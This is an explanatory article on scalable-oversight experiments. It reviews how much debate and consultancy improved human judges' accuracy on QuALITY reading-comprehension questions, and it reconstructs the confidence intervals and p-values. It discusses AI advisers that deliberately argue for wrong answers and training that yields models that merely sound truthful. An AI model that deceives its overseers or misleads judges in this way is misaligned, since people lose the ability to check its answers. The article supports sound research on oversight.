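# How much debate, consultancy and AI assistance improve human judges' accuracy: the reported effect sizes

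## How the experiments work and how a gain is measured

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot fully check. In some of its experiments, a human judge must choose the correct answer to a question while knowing less about it than whoever is offering help. The help may come from two debaters who defend opposite answers, a single adviser who may be defending the wrong one, an AI assistant, or a critique written by an AI system. Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer marked correct. Researchers report how much it rises or falls when the form of help changes.

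### Why anyone tests a judge who knows less

Developers train current AI assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare outputs and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that where raters cannot tell true from false, this training produces models that merely sound truthful.

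*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can recognise success in others that they cannot perform, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. In the hardest tasks, a person cannot judge even the finished answer, because its flaw is too subtle to notice. For these the paper proposes a game in which two AI agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The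 judge needs to follow only the line of argument the agents chose, not every consideration about both places.

In the mathematical version of debate, the judge is a fast algorithm (one that runs in polynomial time). It can settle any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once found, by checking a single proposed answer. If it judges a perfectly played debate instead, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is far larger. People are not such algorithms and real debaters do not play perfectly, so whether debate helps human judges depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

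These experiments need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can, so that someone can mark the judge's work. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested an arrangement she called sandwiching. The AI model sits between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable, and the researchers look for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable one. The experts' judgments are used only to measure how well the less capable group does. A reader commenting on Cotra's post noted that experimenters can create the less capable group by taking people who could do the task and giving them too little time or withholding some relevant facts. Experiments on reading comprehension have since used both methods.

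### QuALITY, and two ways of keeping the judge ignorant

Several of the main debate experiments take their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About three quarters of the questions are about fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction, and the rest are about magazine articles and other non-fiction. The question writers read each text in full and gave every question four answer options.

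Two groups of people then checked the questions. Five annotators per question read the question and options, had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, and then had 5 more seconds to answer. Three or five others read the whole text without a time limit. The HARD subset consists of the 3,360 questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong. To estimate how well people do with the full text, Pang and colleagues took the majority vote of three new readers, which matched the official answer on 93.5% of a sample of questions and on 89.1% of the HARD ones. So even judges who have read the whole story do not reach 100%, partly because readers make mistakes and partly because some official answers are debatable.

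For a debate with two sides, researchers cut the four options to the correct answer and one wrong one, which raises a guessing judge's expected score from 25% to 50%. The choice of wrong option also matters, because a weak one would tend to raise accuracy in every condition and leave less room for any form of help to improve it. Michael and colleagues kept the wrong option that untimed readers had most often named as the best distractor. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) required one that had either fooled at least three of the five hurried annotators or won a majority vote as best distractor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used AI judges, generally drew the wrong option at random.

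Parrish and colleagues used the timed-access design. The judge reads the question and options with no time limit, then starts a 90-second timer. While it runs, the screen shows the whole story and any help the condition provides. Clicking on a quotation scrolls the story to that passage. When the time runs out, the judge has 30 seconds to settle on an answer.

In the hidden-text design of Michael and colleagues, the judge has no time limit but cannot read the story, and learns about it only from the debaters' arguments and the short quotations they choose to reveal. The software marks quotations as verbatim. Without this verification, a debater on the wrong side could invent another story in which that side is right, and Irving and colleagues had warned that debate works only if the revealed material cannot itself be a lie. On average, the quotations in a round could expose at most 1.8% of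 the story.

Michael and colleagues prefer to hide the text because a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay them little attention. Hiding the text also better matches the case that motivates the research, in which the judge has far less knowledge than the system. Kenton and colleagues object that hiding a text creates only one kind of gap. Future systems may surpass their judges in mathematics, logic or factual knowledge, and an experiment cannot show how well debate works in those cases if the judge could have answered by reading for half an hour.

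### Debate, consultancy and the half-correct rule

In a debate, two informed debaters argue for opposite answers, one correct and one incorrect. The experimenter assigns the sides, which guarantees that one debater defends the correct answer. In the original proposal, the agents picked their own answers.

In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the judge read the question and gave each answer a starting probability. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then took turns writing up to 750 characters each, and debaters could use up to 250 of theirs for quotations. At every turn the judge updated the probabilities and chose whether to stop or continue. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Judges therefore did best by reporting honest probabilities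 and not prolonging the debate needlessly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and fixed the length at three rounds and 900 words. Some of their judges read finished transcripts, while others asked questions during the debate. Parrish and colleagues gave each side a single argument and no chance to reply.

In consultancy, a single informed consultant replaces the two debaters and argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's character limits, and Khan and colleagues allowed the consultant 300 words per argument, compared with 150 for each debater, so that the judge could receive about as much text as in a debate.

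The consultant's answer is correct exactly half of the time. This makes consultancy comparable with debate, where the judge starts from even odds between two answers. If consultants were usually right, the judge would have reason to favour their answer before hearing any argument. Michael and colleagues also meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the consultant actively deceives the judge whenever the answer is wrong. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) adds the statistical reason that equal numbers of honest and dishonest sessions let an experimenter examine both with the same precision. The even split also gives a low score to a judge who always defers to the consultant.

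The measured gain from debate over consultancy can depend heavily on how often the consultant argues for the correct answer. Suppose judges hear 100 debates and answer 80 correctly. They also hear 100 consultancies, 50 honest and 50 dishonest. They side with the honest consultant 45 times and reject the dishonest one's answer 25 times, so they answer 70 correctly and debate leads by 10 points. If 90 of the 100 consultancies were honest and the judges were right at the same rates with each kind, they would answer 81 + 5 = 86 correctly. Debate, still at 80, would trail by 6 points.

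Some researchers therefore want the adviser to choose which side to argue. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Roger argues that an untrusted AI may pick its own side provided that developers have trained it to be as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues tested a version without that training. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025), Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery object that such results depend heavily on current models being honest. A judge who believed everything a mostly truthful model said would score very well while exercising no oversight. But experiments in which the adviser is right only half the time can't show how judges behave when they know, as users of real assistants usually do, that the system is right most of the time. Recchia and colleagues designed their studies to address this gap.

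### A gain over what?

"The gain from debate" is meaningful only if the comparison is specified. The table adds three more conditions to the invented experiment, again with 100 judgments in each.

| What the judge receives | Correct out of 100 | Gain of debate over this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two options only (unaided baseline) | 50 | 30 points |
| Consultancy | 70 | 10 points |
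| The debaters' quotations, without arguments | 75 | 5 points |
| Debate | 80 | – |
| The whole text, no time limit (expert accuracy) | 90 | −10 points |

An advocate could truthfully report 30 points and a sceptic could truthfully report 5.

The 30 points are a gain over the unaided baseline, the judge's accuracy with no debater, adviser, assistant or critique. This baseline differs between designs. An unaided judge still skims the story under timed access, but has only the wording of the question under hidden text. Judges with hidden text may still do better than chance, and Khan and colleagues measured 60% accuracy for human judges in that position. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that debate in the hidden-text design also gives the judge pieces of the story that the unaided judge lacks, so the 30 points combine the value of hearing two sides argue with the value of being told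 more.

Comparing debate to quotations alone separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of the quotations. Parrish and colleagues' study had three conditions: the passage alone, the passage with quotations, and the passage with quotations and arguments. Only the difference between the second and third conditions measures what the arguments add.

A gain over consultancy, the main comparison in later debate experiments, mostly measures the value of an opponent. Kenton and colleagues think consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also links debate's advantage over consultancy to this feature. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a win for debate here shows only that hearing both sides beats hearing one side that is wrong half of the time. That result is useful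 but unsurprising, and it cannot rank debate against other methods. The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. With AI judges, Kenton and colleagues found debate ahead of consultancy on every task, but consistently ahead of unaided answering only where the judge lacked the source text.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose replacing judge accuracy with a measure of how much better an adviser does by defending the truth. Their score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an adviser has argued for it, minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an adviser has argued for that. If we treat the shares in the invented experiment as probabilities, consultancy scores ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 and debate scores ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The consultancy score doesn't depend on how often the consultant argues for the true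 answer. The human experiments, however, mainly report accuracy.

### Points, odds and the share of the gap

Write $p_1$ for judge accuracy in the condition of interest, $p_2$ for accuracy in the named comparison, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of judgments. The gain is the plain difference, in percentage points:

$$\text{gain} = p_1 - p_2 = 0.80 - 0.70 = 10 \text{ points}$$

Another hundred judgments in each condition would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this. It is a range computed in such a way that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a difference between two shares the usual approximation is

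$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the invented experiment, the square root is about 0.061 and the interval runs from −2 to 22 points. The data are therefore compatible with debate doing slight harm or producing twice the observed gain. Because the numbers of judgments are under the square root, halving the interval's width takes four times the data. With 400 judgments per condition and the same accuracies, the interval would be 4 to 16 points. The formula treats every judgment as independent, so it overstates the precision of the result when one person judges many questions.

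The odds ratio compares the conditions differently. The odds of a correct judgment are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones, 80/20 = 4 for debate and 70/30 ≈ 2.33 for consultancy:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)} = \frac{4}{2.33} \approx 1.7$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The 95% interval here, by the standard approximation on the logarithmic scale, is about 0.9 to 3.3, which includes 1 just as the interval in points includes 0. With an odds ratio of 1.7, judges here were right 1.14 times as often (80 against 70), not 1.7 times as often.

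Gap recovered relates the result to what was possible. It is the share of the distance between the unaided baseline and expert accuracy that a method closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{p_{\text{method}} - p_{\text{unaided}}}{p_{\text{expert}} - p_{\text{unaided}}} = \frac{80-50}{90-50} = 75\%$$

Consultancy, with 70 correct answers, recovers 50% of the gap. This percentage is easy to understand but rather unreliable, because errors in any of three measurements affect it, and researchers often have to estimate one of them, expert accuracy, indirectly. Khan and colleagues took the 89% accuracy of the QuALITY readers as a lower bound for human experts. Michael and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 92.5% by asking their debaters how sound each official answer was. In the invented experiment, debate recovers 77% of the gap if expert accuracy is 89% and 71% if it is 92.5%.

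### What a p-value adds

Many of the papers report a p-value for the gain, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two conditions really had the same accuracy. If 80 out of 100 answers are correct in one condition and 70 out of 100 in the other, the ordinary test for two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this difference would not be significant.

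A p-value does not measure the size of an effect. A one-point gain, from 70% to 71%, would give a p-value of about 0.03 with 20,000 judgments per condition, lower than the 0.10 for a ten-point gain with 100 judgments per condition. A p-value of 0.10 does not mean there is a 10% chance that debate has no effect, and a p-value above 0.05 does not establish that there is no gain. In the ten-point example, the confidence interval extends to 22 points. A p-value also applies only to the comparison tested. Michael and colleagues report p = 0.04 for debate against consultancy, which does not show how debate would have compared with quotations alone.

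### Why differences shrink near the ceiling

How hard it is to gain ten percentage points depends on the judges' starting accuracy. A rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of their errors, while a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds. An odds ratio of 1.7 raises accuracy from 50% to 63%, from 70% to 80%, from 90% to 94%, and from 95% to 97%. Two studies with different comparison conditions can therefore report different gains in points even if the help multiplied the odds of a correct judgment equally in both.

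Odds ratios can still understate a gain, because the real ceiling in these experiments is below 100%. Suppose that readers with the whole text reach 90% accuracy and judges in the comparison condition already reach 86%. Help that made judges as accurate as those readers would gain 4 points, with an odds ratio of only about 1.5. Gap recovered would correctly be 100%, but only if the accuracies were exact. With 100 judgments in each condition, the confidence interval around the 4-point gain extends about 9 points either way, more than twice the gap.

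## Timed-access experiments: one and two turns of argument gave no gain

Parrish and colleagues reported the earliest results on human judges and debate over QuALITY questions in April 2022. Judges did slightly better when they could see quotations that supported each answer. Adding an argument for each answer did not improve their accuracy further and may have lowered it a little.

### How the single-turn study worked

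Fourteen freelance writers, rather than AI models, wrote the arguments. Each writer read up to 26 stories in full. For each question, a writer defended one of two answers in at most 500 characters and attached one to three quotations ("snippets") from the story. Writers did not know which answer was correct. They earned a bonus of 10 cents whenever a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents whenever a judge chose an incorrect one, because incorrect answers are harder to defend. The released dataset contains 2,944 arguments about 112 texts, covering 1,472 questions with one argument for the correct answer and one for the incorrect answer.

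One question asks what showed the humility of Si Pond, a retired space pilot. The correct answer is that he did not expect to be a celebrity in the Kudos Room, a bar. The incorrect answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended the incorrect answer argued that Pond cared nothing for symbols of prestige, and quoted the story accurately, including a line in which Pond would have preferred something more tangible than a watch. A judge could check that the quotations were real and still be misled.

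The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had scored above 90% on a short reading test. They had 90 seconds with the story. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, a split meant to discourage guessing. Each worker alternated between the three conditions (story alone, story with quotations, and story with quotations and arguments) but never saw the same question in more than one. Each question had three judges per condition.

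Careless judging alone could have produced a null result, so about a tenth of the tasks were checks with an obvious answer. In the conditions with help, for example, the incorrect option came with quotations or an argument from a different question. The median worker got 88.9% of these checks right, and only 6.2% of workers did badly enough to lose access to the task.

### Quotations helped and arguments did not

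Parrish and colleagues plotted how many of the three judges answered each question correctly, but did not report overall accuracy for any condition. Their appendix gives accuracies split by whether the wrong option had qualified through the hurried QuALITY annotators, the untimed readers or, in about half the cases, both. The last two columns below show differences calculated from the published percentages.

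| Wrong option qualified through | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments | Gain from adding quotations | Gain from adding arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% | +5.3 points | −1.6 points |
| Hurried annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% | +3.8 points | −2.8 points |
| Untimed readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% | +9.8 points | −4.6 points |

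The first row covers about half of the questions, so the overall figures fall within narrow ranges however the rest are split between the other two rows. Accuracy was 65% to 69% with the story alone, 73% to 74% with quotations, and 70% to 71% with quotations and arguments. Quotations therefore raised accuracy by 5 to 8 points over the story alone, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 to 3 points. Arguments lowered accuracy in all three rows, so their overall effect is negative under any weighting.

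Accuracy was still 2 to 4 points higher with the quotations and arguments than with the story alone. An experiment without the middle condition would have shown a small gain from debate, and readers would naturally have credited it to the arguments.

Judges with only the story did best on the questions whose wrong options had fooled hurried annotators, though these should have been the hardest for hurried judges. The paper suggests that having two options and a longer time limit made the answer easier to find than it had been for the QuALITY annotators, but acknowledges that this does not explain the whole pattern. The larger loss from arguments in the bottom row is weak evidence, because if a quarter of the questions fall in that row, random error alone gives the difference a margin of nearly 4 points either way.

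### What size of benefit the result excludes

The paper gives no confidence interval for the effect of the arguments, but the published counts allow a reconstruction. With 1,472 questions and three judgments of each, every condition has 4,416 judgments. (The experiment may have included more, since the authors withheld arguments about texts in QuALITY's private test set. More judgments would narrow the interval.) If the questions outside the top row divide evenly between the other two, accuracy was 73.2% with quotations and 70.6% with quotations and arguments, a difference of about −2.7 points before rounding. The margin of error is

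$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.732 \times 0.268}{4416} + \frac{0.706 \times 0.294}{4416}} \approx 0.019$$

and the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to −0.8 points. Taken at face value, this would mean that the arguments did harm.

The judgments were not independent, however, because only 194 people made them, each judging about 23 questions per condition on average. The workers varied a good deal in ability, but some of that variation cancels out when the conditions are compared, because the same questions appeared in every condition and the workers rotated through all three. If we cautiously assume that clustering triples the variance, which is equivalent to counting each question once instead of three times, the interval runs from −5.9 to 0.6 points. It then includes zero, so it is no longer evidence of harm, but it still excludes a benefit of more than about one point.

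The interval would reach a gain of 5 points only if clustering multiplied the variance by about 17. With 23 judgments per worker, each worker would have to be almost always right or almost always wrong, and nothing in the results resembles this. For these arguments and these judges, the study therefore rules out anything close to the gains of roughly 10 points that later debate experiments reported over other comparison conditions. The interval covers only chance variation in the judgments, not how accuracy might change with different writers, longer exchanges or another kind of question.

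In the same reconstruction, the gain from the quotations is distinguishable from zero even with the variance tripled. The margin of error is then about 3.3 points, and the smallest estimate of the gain is 4.6 points.

### How the judges used the arguments

Judges took a median of 69 seconds to answer with the story alone, 54 seconds with quotations, and 57 seconds with quotations and arguments. Two full-length arguments total perhaps 170 words, which most people would need much longer than the extra three seconds to read. Either many judges skipped or skimmed the arguments, or they read them in time they would otherwise have spent on the story.

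In a survey of 91 workers, 51 reported using the arguments, and 21 reported ignoring them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fitted neither group. Workers who reported reading the quotations were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Neither reading the arguments nor mistrusting them made a significant difference to accuracy.

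The arguments did influence which answers judges picked, and some judges responded to how much support an answer appeared to have. For every 10 extra words in an argument, judges became 1.2 points more likely to choose the answer it defended. Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so length did not indicate which answer was correct. Judges also favoured answers with more quotations attached, by 4.2 points per quotation when arguments were present and by 2.8 points when they were not.

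The short time limit is an obvious possible reason for the lack of gain, and Parrish and colleagues had tried other limits with a separate group of pilot judges, some of whom had complained that 60 seconds was too short to read the arguments. Raising the limit to 90 and then 120 seconds made almost no difference, and the slight improvement was mostly among judges who had only the story. Practice did not help much either. Accuracy rose by about 4 points between a worker's first and last ten tasks, and the gain was similar in every condition.

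### A second turn, better judges and the option to abstain

The researchers' leading explanation for the lack of gain was that neither argument rebutted the other. Each writer defended an answer without seeing the opposing case, so no one pointed out to the judge where a misleading argument went wrong. Six months later, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation by adding counter-arguments.

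New freelance writers read the arguments from the first study and wrote replies to them. In one story, a machine is carrying human captives to its "masters", and the incorrect answer is that it is taking them to bounty hunters. The writer who argued for that answer had quoted the word "masters" and inferred bounty hunters from it. The writer who replied pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quoted a passage in which the masters only want to question and examine the captives. Debate is meant to produce this kind of correction. The researchers rated the replies about four of the texts and found that about nine in ten addressed the opposing argument directly. They also scored the arguments and replies on a ten-point scale, and the averages were above 7 for both correct and incorrect answers.

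The judges were also better prepared than the crowdworkers. The researchers hired 32 of 144 applicants on a freelancing platform, ran a pilot, and kept the 16 who answered most accurately once they could see the story. These judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the quotations without the arguments. The study had no story-only condition because the first study had already shown that quotations help.

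Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, the bonuses made abstaining the better choice for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers expected, and several said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining was the better choice for a judge who was less than 75% sure, and told the judges that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly.

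The table gives the published percentages. The last column is computed from them, as correct answers divided by correct and incorrect answers together.

| Judgment and abstention threshold | Help shown with the story | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained | Accuracy without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81.4% |
| First, 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78.1% |
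| First, 75% | Quotations | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82.2% |
| First, 75% | Quotations and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82.0% |
| Second, 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81.0% |
| Second, 60% | Quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 77.7% |
| Second, 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83.0% |
| Second, 75% | Quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 82.9% |

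Under the 60% threshold, judges with arguments were 3.3 points less accurate than judges without them, both before and after the counter-arguments. Under the 75% threshold, the two groups were about equally accurate. The counter-arguments had very little effect. Between the first and second judgments, accuracy with arguments fell by 0.4 points under one threshold and rose by 0.9 under the other, and accuracy without arguments changed by almost the same amounts.

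Leaving out abstentions makes accuracy look higher in a condition where judges abstain more, since they presumably skip the questions they find hardest. Judges with arguments did abstain more under the 75% threshold. If each abstention instead counts as half a correct answer, as if the judge had tossed a coin, judges with arguments score lower than judges without them in all four comparisons, by about 1 point under the 75% threshold and nearly 3 under the 60% threshold.

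### A test with about thirteen judges

To decide whether such differences could be chance, Parrish and colleagues used a repeated-measures analysis of variance. This suits an experiment in which the same people work in every condition, because it compares each judge with himself or herself, and a generally good or bad judge does not distort the result. Here there were three factors with two levels each: arguments or none, first or second judgment, and the two bonus schemes. For a factor with two levels, the test statistic reduces to

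$$F = \left(\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}\right)^2$$

where $\bar d$ is the average change in a judge's accuracy when the factor changes, $s_d$ is how much that change varies from judge to judge, and $n$ is the number of judges. With abstentions removed, none of the three factors had a significant effect on accuracy, and no combination of them did.

The sample size in this formula is the number of judges, regardless of how many questions each answered. A companion test on the full confidence scale has 12 degrees of freedom, which implies 13 judges, three fewer than were selected. With 13 judges, the 95% confidence interval for an average change extends about $0.6\,s_d$ either way. The paper does not report $s_d$. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 5 points, the margin would be 3 points, and with a standard deviation of 10 points it would be 6. The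 average of the four differences in the table is −1.7 points, so with a 6-point margin the data would still be compatible with a true gain of 4 points. The follow-up is therefore much weaker evidence against a modest benefit than the single-turn study, even though its judges were more carefully chosen.

The small sample also weakens the authors' suggestion that arguments may do harm when little is at stake but not when judges have good reason to abstain. If that were true, the effect of arguments would differ between the bonus schemes, and their test found no such interaction. The judges also worked under the 60% threshold before the 75% one, so practice could explain part of any change. The loss of about 3 points under the first scheme resembles the loss in the single-turn study, but the follow-up reused that study's opening arguments, so any weakness in them would affect both results.

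### Explanations for the missing gain

The follow-up makes several explanations for the lack of gain less likely. Judges chosen for their accuracy gained no more from arguments than crowdworkers had, and neither a longer time limit nor direct rebuttals produced a benefit. Parrish and colleagues suspect that the questions were part of the difficulty. When a question had a factual answer, the writer arguing for the wrong answer had to take facts out of context or lie, and was at a clear disadvantage. Other questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Writers could defend either answer to these questions, and a good argument for the worse one was not necessarily deceptive.

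Michael and colleagues, who in 2023 found higher accuracy with debate than with consultancy when judges could not see the story, attribute the earlier null results mainly to the format. The exchanges ended after at most one rebuttal, so the writers could make claims they never had to defend. Debaters who know that the opponent may always get another turn have a reason to avoid claims that will not survive a reply. Michael and colleagues also note that judges could not question the debaters or ask for missing evidence. Finally, they object that judges who can skim the story have less need of the debaters, which is why they hid the text in their own study. The follow-up may have made this problem worse, since two judgments of up to five minutes each would give a determined judge time to read perhaps half of a 5,000-word story.

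Later work supports some of these explanations more than others. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges question AI debaters did not raise accuracy, which counts against the lack of questions as the main cause. There is some evidence from AI judges on the value of further turns. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a weaker model had to decide whether a stronger model's solution to a coding or logic task was correct. It did just as well with the solution and a critic's opening speech as with a full debate that included rebuttals. A model marking code is weak evidence about a person reading fiction, but the result agrees with the two-turn study. The knowledge gap has the best support, since the AI judges of Kenton and colleagues consistently improved on their unaided answers only where they lacked the source text.

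The positive result of Michael and colleagues doesn't show which of their explanations is right, because their experiment changed the length of the debates, the judge's role, access to the text, the debaters and the judges all at once. To isolate the effect of the knowledge gap, an experimenter would have to show the same debates to comparable judges, some with access to the story and some without.

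The two sets of results also conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge sees only what one adviser chooses to reveal. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments still had quotations selected by both sides. Debate could beat consultancy because the opponent brings out evidence that a dishonest consultant would have left out, even if the arguments about that evidence added nothing.

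## Hidden-text experiments with human debaters

Debate first outperformed consultancy in an experiment that Michael and colleagues ran at New York University and published in November 2023. Judges who could not see the story under discussion chose the correct answer in 84% of debates between two people and 74% of consultancies with one person. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

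### Participants, questions and scoring

Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, and participants could not see who else was in a session until they had filled in a feedback form at the end.

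The researchers took their questions from the HARD subset of QuALITY. They used only questions about science-fiction stories, kept those that every untimed reader had answered correctly, and dropped those that could be answered with a sentence or two of context. The study did not separately measure judges' accuracy without help, but 50% is a reasonable estimate because judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates.

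In some pilot debates, the debaters decided together when to stop. They often stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case already looked to someone who had not read the story. The researchers therefore let the judge decide and deducted 0.05 points from the judge's logarithmic score for each extra round. This penalty is small enough that another round is worthwhile even if it only raises a well-calibrated judge's confidence from 90% to 92%, because the expected score before penalties rises from $0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx -0.47$ to −0.40. Debaters scored the logarithm of the judge's final probability on their own answer, with no penalty for length, since a penalty would have given a losing debater a reason to lose faster. The researchers paid judges by the hour regardless of their scores and used leaderboards to motivate them.

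One question about a story called *The Cool War* shows how an opponent can help a judge. Judges had to decide why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer was that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one was that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance near the United States, and the judge moved to 70% for the wrong answer. The honest debater then quoted a later passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the correct answer. In a separate session, a consultant defended the wrong answer with much the same Cold War argument. No opponent was there to point out the planted invoice, and the judge did not reach the correct answer. Michael and colleagues chose this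 example for the contrast, so the two sessions are not typical.

### The gain from human debate

The table gives the results for all 413 sessions. The intervals and the numbers of correct judgments are reconstructions.

| Condition | Sessions | Correct | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 130 | 84% | 79% to 90% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
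| Human consultancy | 96 | 71 | 74% | 65% to 83% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 68 | 78% | 69% to 87% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 61 | 80% | 71% to 89% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The paper reports accuracy in whole percentages, and either 129 or 130 correct judgments would round to the 84% reported for human debate. Its error analysis points to 130. The researchers tagged each wrongly judged human session with one or more causes and reported each cause as a share of the errors. The consultancy shares are all multiples of 4%, which fits 25 errors, and the debate shares fit 24. Subtracting these from the total number of sessions in each format gives 71 correct judgments for consultancy and 130 for debate. These counts are derived from rounded figures, not from the sessions themselves, which Michael, Rein and Bowman (2023) released as a dataset.

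The gain from human debate over human consultancy is then 84.4 − 74.0 = 10.5 points, with a margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.844 \times 0.156}{154} + \frac{0.740 \times 0.260}{96}} \approx 0.105$$

The 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage over consultancy runs from 0 to 21 percentage points. The odds ratio is 1.9, with an interval from 1.02 to 3.6. These data are about as consistent with debate removing most of the errors judges make in consultancy as with debate hardly helping.

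The ordinary test for two proportions gives p = 0.043 with these counts, which matches the published 0.04. The result is fragile, because if one more debate had ended in a wrong judgment, p would have been 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. It is also about 0.06 with a continuity correction, which adjusts for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts, though some statisticians think this correction is too cautious. An appendix to the paper lists 155 human debates instead of 154, and p rises to 0.056 if the judge got the extra debate wrong. A gain that only just reaches significance in a small study also tends to overstate the true effect.

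Debate closed 81% of the gap between an assumed unaided baseline of 50% and the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%. Debaters revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultants 5.8%, so debate's advantage did not come from showing judges more of the text. The paper also describes debates as 68% as long as consultancies, but that figure matches the ratio of rounds (2.7 to 4.0). The debaters together wrote more per round than a consultant did (1,319 characters compared with 1,004), and multiplying characters per round by the number of rounds makes debates about 89% as long as consultancies.

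The judges' scores look much worse than their accuracy. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. The penalty explains some of this, since it lowers scores by about 0.2 over four rounds. Confident mistakes also lower scores a lot, because a judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores −6.6. Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they reported high confidence. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 11 points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies.

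### Does debate improve with the skill of the debaters?

GPT-4 argued much less well than the students. It quoted less than half as much new evidence per round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. Judges also rated it lower for answering its opponent's points. Michael and colleagues conclude that, if GPT-4 represents low skill and the students high skill, judges' accuracy rose with skill in debate, from 78% to 84%, but fell in consultancy, from 80% to 74%. Accuracy under an oversight method should rise with skill, since future AI systems will presumably argue better than current ones.

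These differences are small compared with their uncertainty, as the reconstructed intervals show.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate minus human consultancy | +10.5 points | 0 to 21 |
| GPT-4 debate minus GPT-4 consultancy | −2.1 points | −15 to 10 |
| Difference between these two gains | 12.6 points | −4 to 29 |
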